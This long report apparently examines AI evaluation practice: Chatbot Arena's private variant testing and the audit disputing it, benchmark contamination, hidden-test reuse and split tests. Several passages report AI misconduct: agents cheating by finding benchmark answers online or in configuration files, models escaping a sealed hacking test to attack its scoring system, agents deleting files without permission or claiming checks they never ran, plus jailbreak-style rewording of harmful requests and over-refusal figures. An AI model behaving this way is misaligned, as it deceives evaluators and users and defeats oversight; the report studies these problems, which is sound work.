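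The code and documentation have improved. Arena released the leaderboard history partly because outsiders had studied and criticized the rankings. In February 2026, it began funding independent academic research on evaluation.

The record on releasing votes is less favorable. Before the company existed, outsiders could download roughly two-thirds of all the votes users had cast, though mostly without the text. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* presents the 140,000 conversations, a larger set than either of the earlier ones. But later in 2025 LMArena was reporting more than 2 million votes per month, so the release equals about 7% of one month's votes.

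Arena says in its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that anyone can audit the leaderboard using the public data. Outsiders can run the code on the released votes to check that the method works as Arena describes, but they can't recompute this week's ranking without the unreleased votes. Releasing all the data would have drawbacks too, since conversations can contain personal information and developers could train on the prompts.

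### What the 2025 audit found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this in the paper. Another author, Sanmi Koyejo, co-founded Virtue AI. Their interest began in 2024, when Cohere noticed that one of its open models was appearing in fewer battles than proprietary models. Cohere asked the operators why, and during those discussions learned that some providers were privately testing several variants of a model at once.

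To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues used a script to collect 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and ask the anonymous models who they were. They counted a model as a private Meta variant if it had an unfamiliar name, such as "polus", and replied that it was Llama, trained by Meta. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the collection shouldn't have affected the ratings.

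"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and seven from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Another 16 Meta variants were on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, bringing Meta's total to 43. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Models can be wrong about who made them, so a few of these attributions may be mistaken. Meta was about to release Llama 4, so its total was probably higher than usual.

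Providers could withdraw their private variants, and the public saw a score only for the model each provider eventually released. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta in its abstract, but says that one provider tested 27 variants and then published a model that took second place.

That second-place model was not the one Meta released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard. There were also doubts about how well rankings reflected usefulness. The Decoder reported that one researcher found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday work, although it ranked much lower on the leaderboard.

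Exposure was also unequal. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup. More battles make a rating more precise. They also bring in more data, because a provider that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to it. When another company hosted the model, its provider could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share of the data from its share of the battles:

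- OpenAI: 20.4%
- Google: 19.2%
- 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from all providers: 29.7%
- 41 fully open-source models: 8.9%

To test whether such data helps, the authors trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, where GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a small Llama model. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% overall. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The training apparently made the model better at Arena-style prompts without making it more knowledgeable.

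One reason may be that prompts repeat. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. A provider that has one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's, even though users can ask anything they like.

The operators had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to users but listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the rankings because the prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that is good at Russian would keep a rating based mostly on English. In the paper's simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through could change the order of all four.

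### What picking the best of 27 is worth

Suppose a provider submits 27 equally good variants. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error with standard deviation σ, because only a limited number of users vote. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each has an 84% chance of being below +1σ. The chance that all 27 are below it is 0.84^27, or about 1%, so at least one variant will almost certainly be rated more than σ above its true rating.

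The highest of 27 ratings is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the published rating is on average 20 points higher than the model deserves.

| Variants tested | Average overstatement of the best one | If σ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 22 points |

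Ten points is a realistic value for σ. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so σ is about 11 points. After 3,000 votes, it is about 6.

An advantage of 20 points raises the expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to only 53%, but it can still move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

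The calculation assumes that the variants are equally good. In practice they differ, so a provider that picks the highest scorer is selecting partly for luck and partly for what users prefer. The researchers submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Chance could account for some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

### The operators' reply

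LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the audit, and on several points the company is right.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives incompatible results, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores, so the simulation couldn't show how large the gain was on the real site. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives about 14 for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible.

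LMArena also correctly pointed out that the two scores for the identical Cohere models were within each other's margins of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that tests many variants and publishes the best is exploiting random variation within that margin.

Both sides are partly right about secrecy. LMArena had published a policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, so the practice wasn't secret. But in its reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier one had not. LMArena added that every provider had the same right to test, subject to capacity, and that it had helped Cohere with nine unreleased models since January 2025. According to the paper, Cohere had never tested a private variant before the experiments for the paper began. The evidence shows that providers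 used private testing very unequally. It doesn't show that LMArena refused anyone, although a provider that didn't know about the option could hardly have used it.

LMArena was also right that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge, and not by votes on the live site. But the company has since produced its own evidence that training on its votes helps. In October 2026, Arena described a training method for image generators that combined 5 million Arena votes with scores based on written criteria. The method raised one model to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The written criteria may account for some of the improvement, and the result may not apply to text models, but it makes the concern about unequal access to data hard to dismiss.

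The dispute over open models was largely about definitions. LMArena complained that the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight models such as Llama, and said the correct share was 40.9%. The paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, which is 2.3 percentage points lower than LMArena's.

LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. According to its current policy, the software reweights votes so that sampling rates don't bias the scores. If the reweighting works as described, a model that appears ten times as often gets a more precise rating but not a higher one, though its provider still gets far more data.

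### How the rules have changed

The company has dealt with some of the criticisms. It now keeps a public list of retired models. A provider that wants a score before its official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule would have covered Meta's customized Llama 4.

Arena also labels some scores as preliminary. In 2025, LMArena planned to do this only when a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The 30 April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extends the label to any model that providers tested anonymously before release. The label now stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, with no definite threshold.

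How well this works depends on what Arena does with the old votes. If 27 equally good variants each get 1,000 private votes, the top-rated one's rating is about 22 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes and counts all 3,000, the error shrinks to about 7 points. If it counts only the fresh votes, the error disappears. The policy doesn't specify which method Arena uses, but the company can rescore a model using only fresh votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month.

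Fresh votes correct a rating that was high by luck, but not one that is high because Arena's users like the model's answers. If a provider tries 27 styles of answer and keeps the most popular one, its higher rating will last, whether or not the model has become more useful elsewhere. This may even be a legitimate way to win on a leaderboard of user preference. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help providers find their best models.

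Arena has not adopted the audit's two most important recommendations, which were to publish the score of every tested variant and to limit how many a provider could test, for example to three at a time. Providers may still test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately, so the public can't tell how many variants a provider tested to get a high score. Arena also gives providers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. Its rules allow up to 80% of battles to include an unreleased model.

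One later change made Arena's sampling rules slightly vaguer. The April policy gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. The current version omits the example and mentions adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience."

The strongest remaining criticisms are selective disclosure and unequal access to data. The claim of a 100-point advantage has not held up, nor has the suggestion that private testing was completely secret. Repeated private testing is also a problem for other hidden tests, because developers learn a little more about the items from each result.

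### What the company form changed

Incorporation can't have caused the problems in the audit, because they came first. LMArena published its policy on unreleased models more than a year before the company existed, and Singh and colleagues collected their sample of private variants in the three months before April 2025. The audit contains no evidence that the operators were already thinking about a company and wanted to stay on good terms with the large labs, though they may have been. Singh and colleagues suggest that a small, overworked team made one concession after another to large providers, and academic status evidently didn't prevent this.

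What the company did change is who pays for testing. AI Evaluations turned something the project had done for free into its main source of income. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, Arena's revenue grows with the number of evaluations, battles, votes and prompts that customers run through the platform. A limit of three variants per provider would have cost the academic project very little. It could now cost Arena sales to its biggest customers. This gives the company a financial reason to reject the limit, though LMArena had defended unlimited testing before it had a paid product, and there is no documented case of Arena changing a ranking to please a customer. (How such conflicts of interest affect evaluators in general is a larger question.)

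The money has also paid for work on the method. Since March 2026, for example, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. Before counting these votes in May, it found that users favored the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate its effect and remove it from the models' strengths, and explained the change in its changelog. Academics could have made the same correction, but the changelog has entries for most working days of the summer and autumn of 2026, a pace that would be hard to sustain with a handful of students.

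Users' votes now have more commercial uses. They power Max, a service that sends each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well, and AutoEvals, which ranks models with an AI judge trained on past votes. Users get something in return, including free access to leading models, but the votes of people who joined a free community project are now an asset for a company worth $3.1 billion. Labs also benefited from users' votes before 2025, but the operators weren't selling the labs anything then.

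Arena has also started to test safety. Its *Product Changelog* records the launch of the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, the day before reports of the latest funding round. The index compares 27 models on unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work, rather than on which answers people preferred. It draws on 90,000 sessions in which AI agents did real tasks for users. Arena found that newer models generally did better, but even leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they hadn't run.

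## Test-set contamination when test items become private

Chatbot Arena receives new prompts every day, but most safety benchmarks are fixed lists. Companies that sell tests keep the items secret to protect them from contamination, with good reason, since contamination is common and, for some recent models, severe. But a private test set prevents only some forms of contamination, and its scores can become less reliable when developers take the same hidden test repeatedly.

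### How test items leak

Many leaks start with a web crawl. Developers train models on collections of web pages, and a crawler that visits a dataset site or code repository may copy any benchmark there. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For 13.8% of them, the top results contained much of the question's wording and the exact answer. These answers were easy to collect, but the finding doesn't show that any particular developer trained on them.

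A developer can also deliberately train on a benchmark. Outsiders can rarely distinguish this from accidental training, because a model that has memorized the test gives the same answers either way.

Many developers try to clean their training data by deleting passages that share long runs of words with a benchmark. Paraphrased or translated test items pass this filter. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) reached GPT-4's level on a test after training on reworded test items.

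A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test, even if the benchmark came out after the model's training ended.

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, according to what would prevent it:

| Type | Example | Does a private test set prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contains the test item or a paraphrase of it | Yes, as long as the items stay secret |
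| Derivative | The training data contains the published case report behind a medical question | No |
| Temporal | The test asks for a prediction, but the outcome was known before training ended | No |
| Distributional | The training data contains thousands of tasks built on the same template | No |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Only in part |

The last entry implies more protection than Angulo and colleagues do, who argue that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. An agent can't find an item on a dataset site if nobody has posted it there, but it may still find the material the item came from, or an answer that the evaluator left in the test environment.

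### How much contamination raises scores

In 2024, Scale AI measured contamination by creating a private counterpart to GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems that had been public since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) describes the new test, GSM1k, which contains 1,205 problems written by people in the same style. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. The new test was therefore no harder, so a model that did worse on it had probably learned something specific to GSM8k.

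The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Scores fell at almost every model size in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had not simply memorized answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models had seen GSM8k too but were good enough to solve new problems anyway. Their evidence is that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

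Some recent models appear much more contaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one question. After answering, the models kept writing, and some reproduced other items from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in the original ("examble"). The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for any item it could reproduce.

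| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | Average score | Average without credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last after the adjustment. The adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the researchers counted only exact matches, so they would have missed paraphrases.

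Models that work as agents show similar signs. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, requires a four-part harmonization in the style of Bach but doesn't specify the singers' ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the grading script checks, although the script is hidden from the agent. During normal work, the model's output mentioned hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

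It is less clear how often contamination changes a ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 released models and found that contamination mostly raised their scores by similar amounts. To test how much leakage their method could detect, the researchers calibrated it on 74 small models, most of which they had deliberately trained on test items. The finding is compatible with ERNIE's fall, because a model that is far more contaminated than the others can still rank too high.

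A ranking that stays correct despite contamination is more useful for capability tests than for safety tests. A customer who wants the best programming model needs only the ranking, but a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% or 10% of cases needs the actual rate. Contamination can make every model on the list look safer than it is.

The effect of leakage on scores also varies by benchmark. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of the items in six benchmarks had leaked. Models did significantly better on the leaked items in ARC and HellaSwag, but leakage made little difference on MMLU.

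Outsiders may find contamination harder to detect in future. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a model on test items and then applied reinforcement learning, which is now a standard stage of training. The study scored each detection method on how well it separated items used in training from items that were not, with 50% equivalent to guessing. One method fell from 57% after 64 steps of reinforcement learning to 53% after 156. Another, which uses a reference model for comparison, still scored 88% after 64 steps, so detection is still possible.

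### Looking up answers during the test

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measurement of lookup, also comes from Scale AI. The researchers gave three of Perplexity's search agents the questions from three benchmarks and logged every page the agents retrieved. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark, with the answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent discarded its own calculation and submitted the answer it had found. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

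NIST later reported that blocking the site had reduced performance by about 15%, without mentioning that this applied only to the affected questions. A 15-point drop on 3% of the questions lowers the overall score by less than half a point, though that can still matter at the top of a close leaderboard. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025, and these almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

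Blocking one site isn't enough to prevent contamination, because people copy benchmark questions into papers and blogs. On two of the three benchmarks, scores also fell when the agents were limited to pages published before the benchmark's release.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own tests for the same behavior. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, it found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the solution online, and one in which o3 did. Some agents also found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file, which keeping the test items private would not prevent. CAISI describes successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common.

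The usual defense is to cut off the model's internet access, but even this can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test's sealed environment and into another organization's systems. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety settings for the test. It first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they were attacking the scoring system. This is a single case, but it involved the kind of model that evaluators most want to test.

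### Do models fail on new safety prompts?

Contamination works differently in a safety benchmark because there is often no answer to memorize. The right response to most harmful requests is a refusal, so a developer that trains on the published prompts teaches the model to refuse them. This is good safety training unless the model learns to refuse only the published prompts.

Models that refuse published prompts often comply with reworded ones. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that ten models complied with an average of 11% of HarmBench's requests as published, but with 79% after the researchers removed the openly alarming wording. This doesn't prove contamination, since a model that has never seen HarmBench could behave the same way if its safety training taught it to react to alarming words. Golchin and Wetter also examined AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests.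 By one measure, more than 45% of its prompts are almost identical to another prompt in the set, so a model that has learned to refuse one will probably refuse several.

Guardrail models also scored lower on new prompts than on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. A model from IBM had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points.

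The two sets are not equivalent. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. Harmless prompts may be easier to classify, but this can't explain the gap. Even if Qwen3Guard got every harmless public prompt right, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful ones, and it can't have caught more than 36% of the new harmful ones. A more serious problem is that many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research, which may make them harder to classify. Young suspects contamination, and it may well account for part of the drop, but the test can't show how much.

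*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) made a more careful comparison using TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The researchers wrote a new version of its section on misconceptions and used it only after four checks found it indistinguishable from the original. They compared the scores of 20 models on the two versions. For three of the models, they also measured how often the model could reproduce the original items, and all three scored substantially better on the public version than on the new one. Because the two versions are so similar, this is much stronger evidence that the public items had leaked into training data. But the study covers one topic and models from 2024, and truthfulness is quite different from refusing harmful requests.

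The evidence on safety benchmarks is weaker than the evidence on math and programming benchmarks. Models and guardrails clearly do better on familiar harmful prompts than on unfamiliar ones, but it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from training on the benchmark and how much from training that was too narrow. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* didn't include any safety benchmarks.

### What a private test set leaves open

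Crawlers can't collect unpublished test items, which is a large gain for a new benchmark. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to its developer.

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much test material researchers gave OpenAI by using ChatGPT during its first year. It examines 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, researchers had entered test items on ChatGPT's website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users wrote. These 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, though OpenAI may not have trained on any of them. OpenAI's policy excluded data sent through the API, its paid connection for software, so evaluators could have avoided this risk by using the API.

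An evaluator who uses an API relies on the developer's promise not to train on the test items. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k through APIs. They thought developers were unlikely to train on the problems, but kept a few in reserve in case any did. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents, has a private set that its creators never sent to a public API. Instead, they ran it on their own copies of the models on Microsoft's cloud, which didn't pass the prompts to the developers. Smaller evaluators may struggle to get such an arrangement, and Google DeepMind's trial of a sealed environment shows how much infrastructure a full technical solution needs.

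Commercialization adds another possible leak when the same company, such as Scale AI, sells both tests and training data. The company could keep every test item secret and still sell a developer thousands of tasks written by the same experts, with the same instructions and in the same categories. In the toaster example, the hidden test would contain the fake toaster review, and the training data would contain fake reviews of kettles, blenders and lamps. The developer's model would then do well on the toaster item but might still write a fake reference for a job applicant.

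Angulo and colleagues would call this distributional contamination. They check for it by changing the names, numbers or irrelevant details in each item and measuring how far the score drops. The closest evidence is Singh and colleagues' experiment with training on Chatbot Arena data. There is no documented case of a Scale AI customer gaining on the company's private tests this way, but such a gain would be hard for outsiders to notice because they can't see the test or the training data.

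Scale AI, whose staff produced GSM1k and the study of lookup, benefits commercially if people distrust public tests. The results don't look slanted, though, since GSM1k showed little sign of contamination in the leading models.

### Reusing one hidden test

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) show how misleading scores can become when a developer repeatedly uses the same hidden test.

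Suppose a test has n items and each answer is right or wrong. A model's true accuracy is the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of similar items. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score is off by more than ε:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If a developer chooses k models before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

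ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 1,000 items, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for one model and 6.4 points for 100 models. It grows slowly with the number of models because it scales as √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of items.

This reasoning fails when the developer uses earlier scores to design later submissions, because the new models then depend on the test items. Blum and Hardt give an extreme example. A developer who knows nothing about 1,000 yes-or-no questions submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random. Each sheet gets about half the answers right, usually within a couple of points. The developer then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so all 100 sheets now beat chance, by about 1.3 points on average. For the final submission, the developer answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets.

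The vote combines many tiny advantages into a large one. On any question, the correct answer's expected lead grows in proportion to k, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √k. So the final sheet beats chance by roughly (1/π)√(k/n), or 10 points in this example. It scores about 60% on the hidden test but would score 50% on new questions.

| Scores the developer has seen | Best single random sheet | Majority vote of all sheets | Either sheet on new questions |
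|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The second column shows the gain from picking the best of many attempts, which was the issue with private variants on Chatbot Arena. The third shows the gain from learning from every score. Ignoring constants, for n = 1,000 and k = 100, the second column's gain is √(ln 100 / 1,000), or about 7 points, and the third's is √(100 / 1,000), or about 32 points. These figures describe worst-case rather than typical error.

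Evaluators can reduce what developers learn about a private test set from repeated submissions. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. Dwork and colleagues' method adds a little random noise to some results. Evaluators can also limit the number of attempts, as Singh and colleagues recommended for Chatbot Arena.

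Overfitting of this kind has usually been small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. Participants could check their scores repeatedly on one part of the hidden data, while another part, used only once, decided the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed. Competitors were generally trying to build good models rather than extract the answers, and a better model tends to score higher on both parts.

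This is reassuring about tests that return only a score, but commercial safety tests often return much more, because customers are paying to find out what went wrong. A developer with Gray Swan's transcripts, for example, can read the prompts and train on them without needing a voting scheme. MLCommons partly avoids this by keeping its practice prompts separate from the official ones, so developers can study their failures without seeing the final test.

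### A simulation of private tests

A hidden test can be free of contamination and still measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market to explore how this might happen. The simulation runs for 40 monthly rounds, in which six developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and 51 groups of users choose between the developers' models. The market also has funders, a regulator and news coverage. Language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

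Each simulated model has six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark gives each ability a weight, and the score is the weighted sum plus random noise. User satisfaction is also a weighted sum of these abilities, but its weights reflect what users need. A benchmark's gap is the difference between the score and the satisfaction of the users it fits best.

When language models made the decisions, switching all 13 benchmarks from public to private narrowed the gap on ten and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With fixed rules instead, the switch narrowed the gap on nine and widened it on four.

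The gap changes because the private tests weight abilities slightly differently from the public ones. The public clinical test gives most weight to knowledge. Its private version gives more weight to reasoning, which developers have improved more because it counts for more across the benchmarks as a whole. Suppose a hypothetical model has a reasoning ability of 0.8 and a knowledge ability of 0.6. If the public test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the model scores 0.67. If the private test weights them at 45% and 55%, the same model scores 0.71, although its users are no better off.

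The simulation is weaker evidence about the effect of secrecy than it first appears. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only the reporting, each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, which is close to chance. The main result is about hidden tests that measure a different mix of skills from the public ones. The simulation also represents memorization and other forms of contamination only through this change of weights, so it can't be used to estimate how much a private test helps by preventing leaks.

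The count depends on benchmark weights and user needs that are partly guesses. When Dave and colleagues measured satisfaction only among the users who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched from narrowing to widening or the reverse. They present their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards, which is about as strong a claim as the results can support.

In a smaller experiment, developers can pay the evaluator to let them submit several versions of a model per round, keep the best score and get early information about what new benchmarks reward. In the two runs with language models, the average gap between score and satisfaction widened slightly. Market concentration fell in both, whereas 30 runs with fixed rules gave weak evidence of a rise. Two runs are far too few to show what payment does. The simulation also leaves out companies that sell training data,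 so it can't address vendors that sell both data and tests.

Virtue AI co-founder Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote the paper, which lists Koyejo under Stanford and doesn't mention the company in its acknowledgments. Readers should have been told about Koyejo's role at Virtue AI, even though the main finding doesn't obviously help the company, since it casts doubt on private tests as a general cure for contamination.

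### Split tests

An evaluator can publish some of the items and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then read real examples and run part of the test themselves, and the evaluator can compare each model's scores on the two sets. If a model does much better on the public items, it was probably trained on them.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), another Scale AI benchmark, has 500 public prompts written to get help with weapons, terrorism, fraud and other crimes, and a further set kept private to guard against contamination. Three AI models judge each reply by answering four to seven yes-or-no questions that experts wrote for that prompt. On the public set, 26 models had average risk scores ranging from 14 out of 100 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78 for DeepSeek-R1.

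Each dangerous prompt is also paired with a harmless one. For example, a request to plan a modern version of a famous robbery is paired with a request to describe the original. The harmless prompts are used to identify models that refuse too much, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 22% of them. They could also help to detect crude training on the public set, because a model that had learned to refuse anything resembling the dangerous prompts would refuse many of the harmless ones too.

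Knight and colleagues reported scores only for the public set of FORTRESS and said that results on the private set would follow. Comparing scores on the two sets could reveal contamination, but the published results do not yet show whether there is any.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI systems for harmful medical advice, shows that the method can work. 30% of its cases are public and 70% are private. Its creators deliberately built two contaminated systems. One received the public cases and the experts' recommendations along with each question, and the other was a small model they trained on the public cases. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

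*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, found the opposite in ordinary models. Across 47 model configurations, public and private scores correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out for doing better on the public items. Contamination is evidently not inevitable, at least soon after release.

Small gaps between scores on the public and private halves of a test are hard to interpret. If a model's underlying failure rate is 20% and each half has 500 prompts, chance alone will often produce a difference of two or three points, and only a gap of about five points or more would be convincing evidence of a real difference. The private items may also be harder. Comparing many models helps, because harder items should lower every model's score, while contamination should affect some models more than others.

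The check also stops working if the private half leaks. A developer that kept the prompts from earlier tests could train on both halves, and the gap would close when the scores were least reliable. To prevent this, Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing a fixed share of the hidden items in every round and publishing the retired ones for research. Zhang and colleagues similarly promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest. Rotation needs a steady supply of new items, which paying customers could fund, but it also requires the company to give away old items that it might prefer to sell as training data.

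## Reproducing results when the test is closed

Keeping test items private stops developers from training on them, but it also limits how well outsiders can check the results. How much outsiders can still check depends on which parts of the test are closed and what they want to know.

### Four kinds of check

Someone who doubts a published score could run the test again, check the items for mistakes, rescore the replies the evaluator saved, or write new items and see whether the finding holds.

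| Check | Question it answers | Closed parts that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | Did the evaluator get and report the right number? | Items, harness or judge; any one is enough |
| Inspect the items | Does the test contain mistakes? | Items, including answer keys |
| Rescore saved outputs | Did the judge mark the replies correctly? | Outputs; also the judge, if the aim is to confirm its own verdicts |
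| Repeat the finding with new items | Is the finding true beyond these particular items? | Harness, judge, or the rules for writing items |

Outsiders can't run the first two checks on Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker because Gray Swan publishes the scores but not the scenarios. Publishing the saved replies would make the third check possible, but readers can often infer the test items from the replies. For example, someone who reads a fake five-star review of a toaster can guess roughly what the prompt was.

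The fourth check suits private tests best because the original items can stay secret, but it helps to have some of them to imitate. Scale AI's annotators could match GSM1k to GSM8k because GSM8k was public. If the new items produce different results from the old ones, it may be hard to tell which set is flawed.

### Perspective API, a judge that changed

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, the free online service that DecodingTrust used to score toxicity. It rates a text from 0 to 1, and researchers often count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. RealToxicityPrompts is a public dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, chosen by their Perspective scores, with 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. To test a model, researchers give it the first half of a sentence and use Perspective again to score the continuation.

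Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and didn't announce every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by sending the RealToxicityPrompts texts through Perspective again in February 2023. The same texts received different scores than they had in 2020.

| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
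|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% (the paper gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts), even though 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

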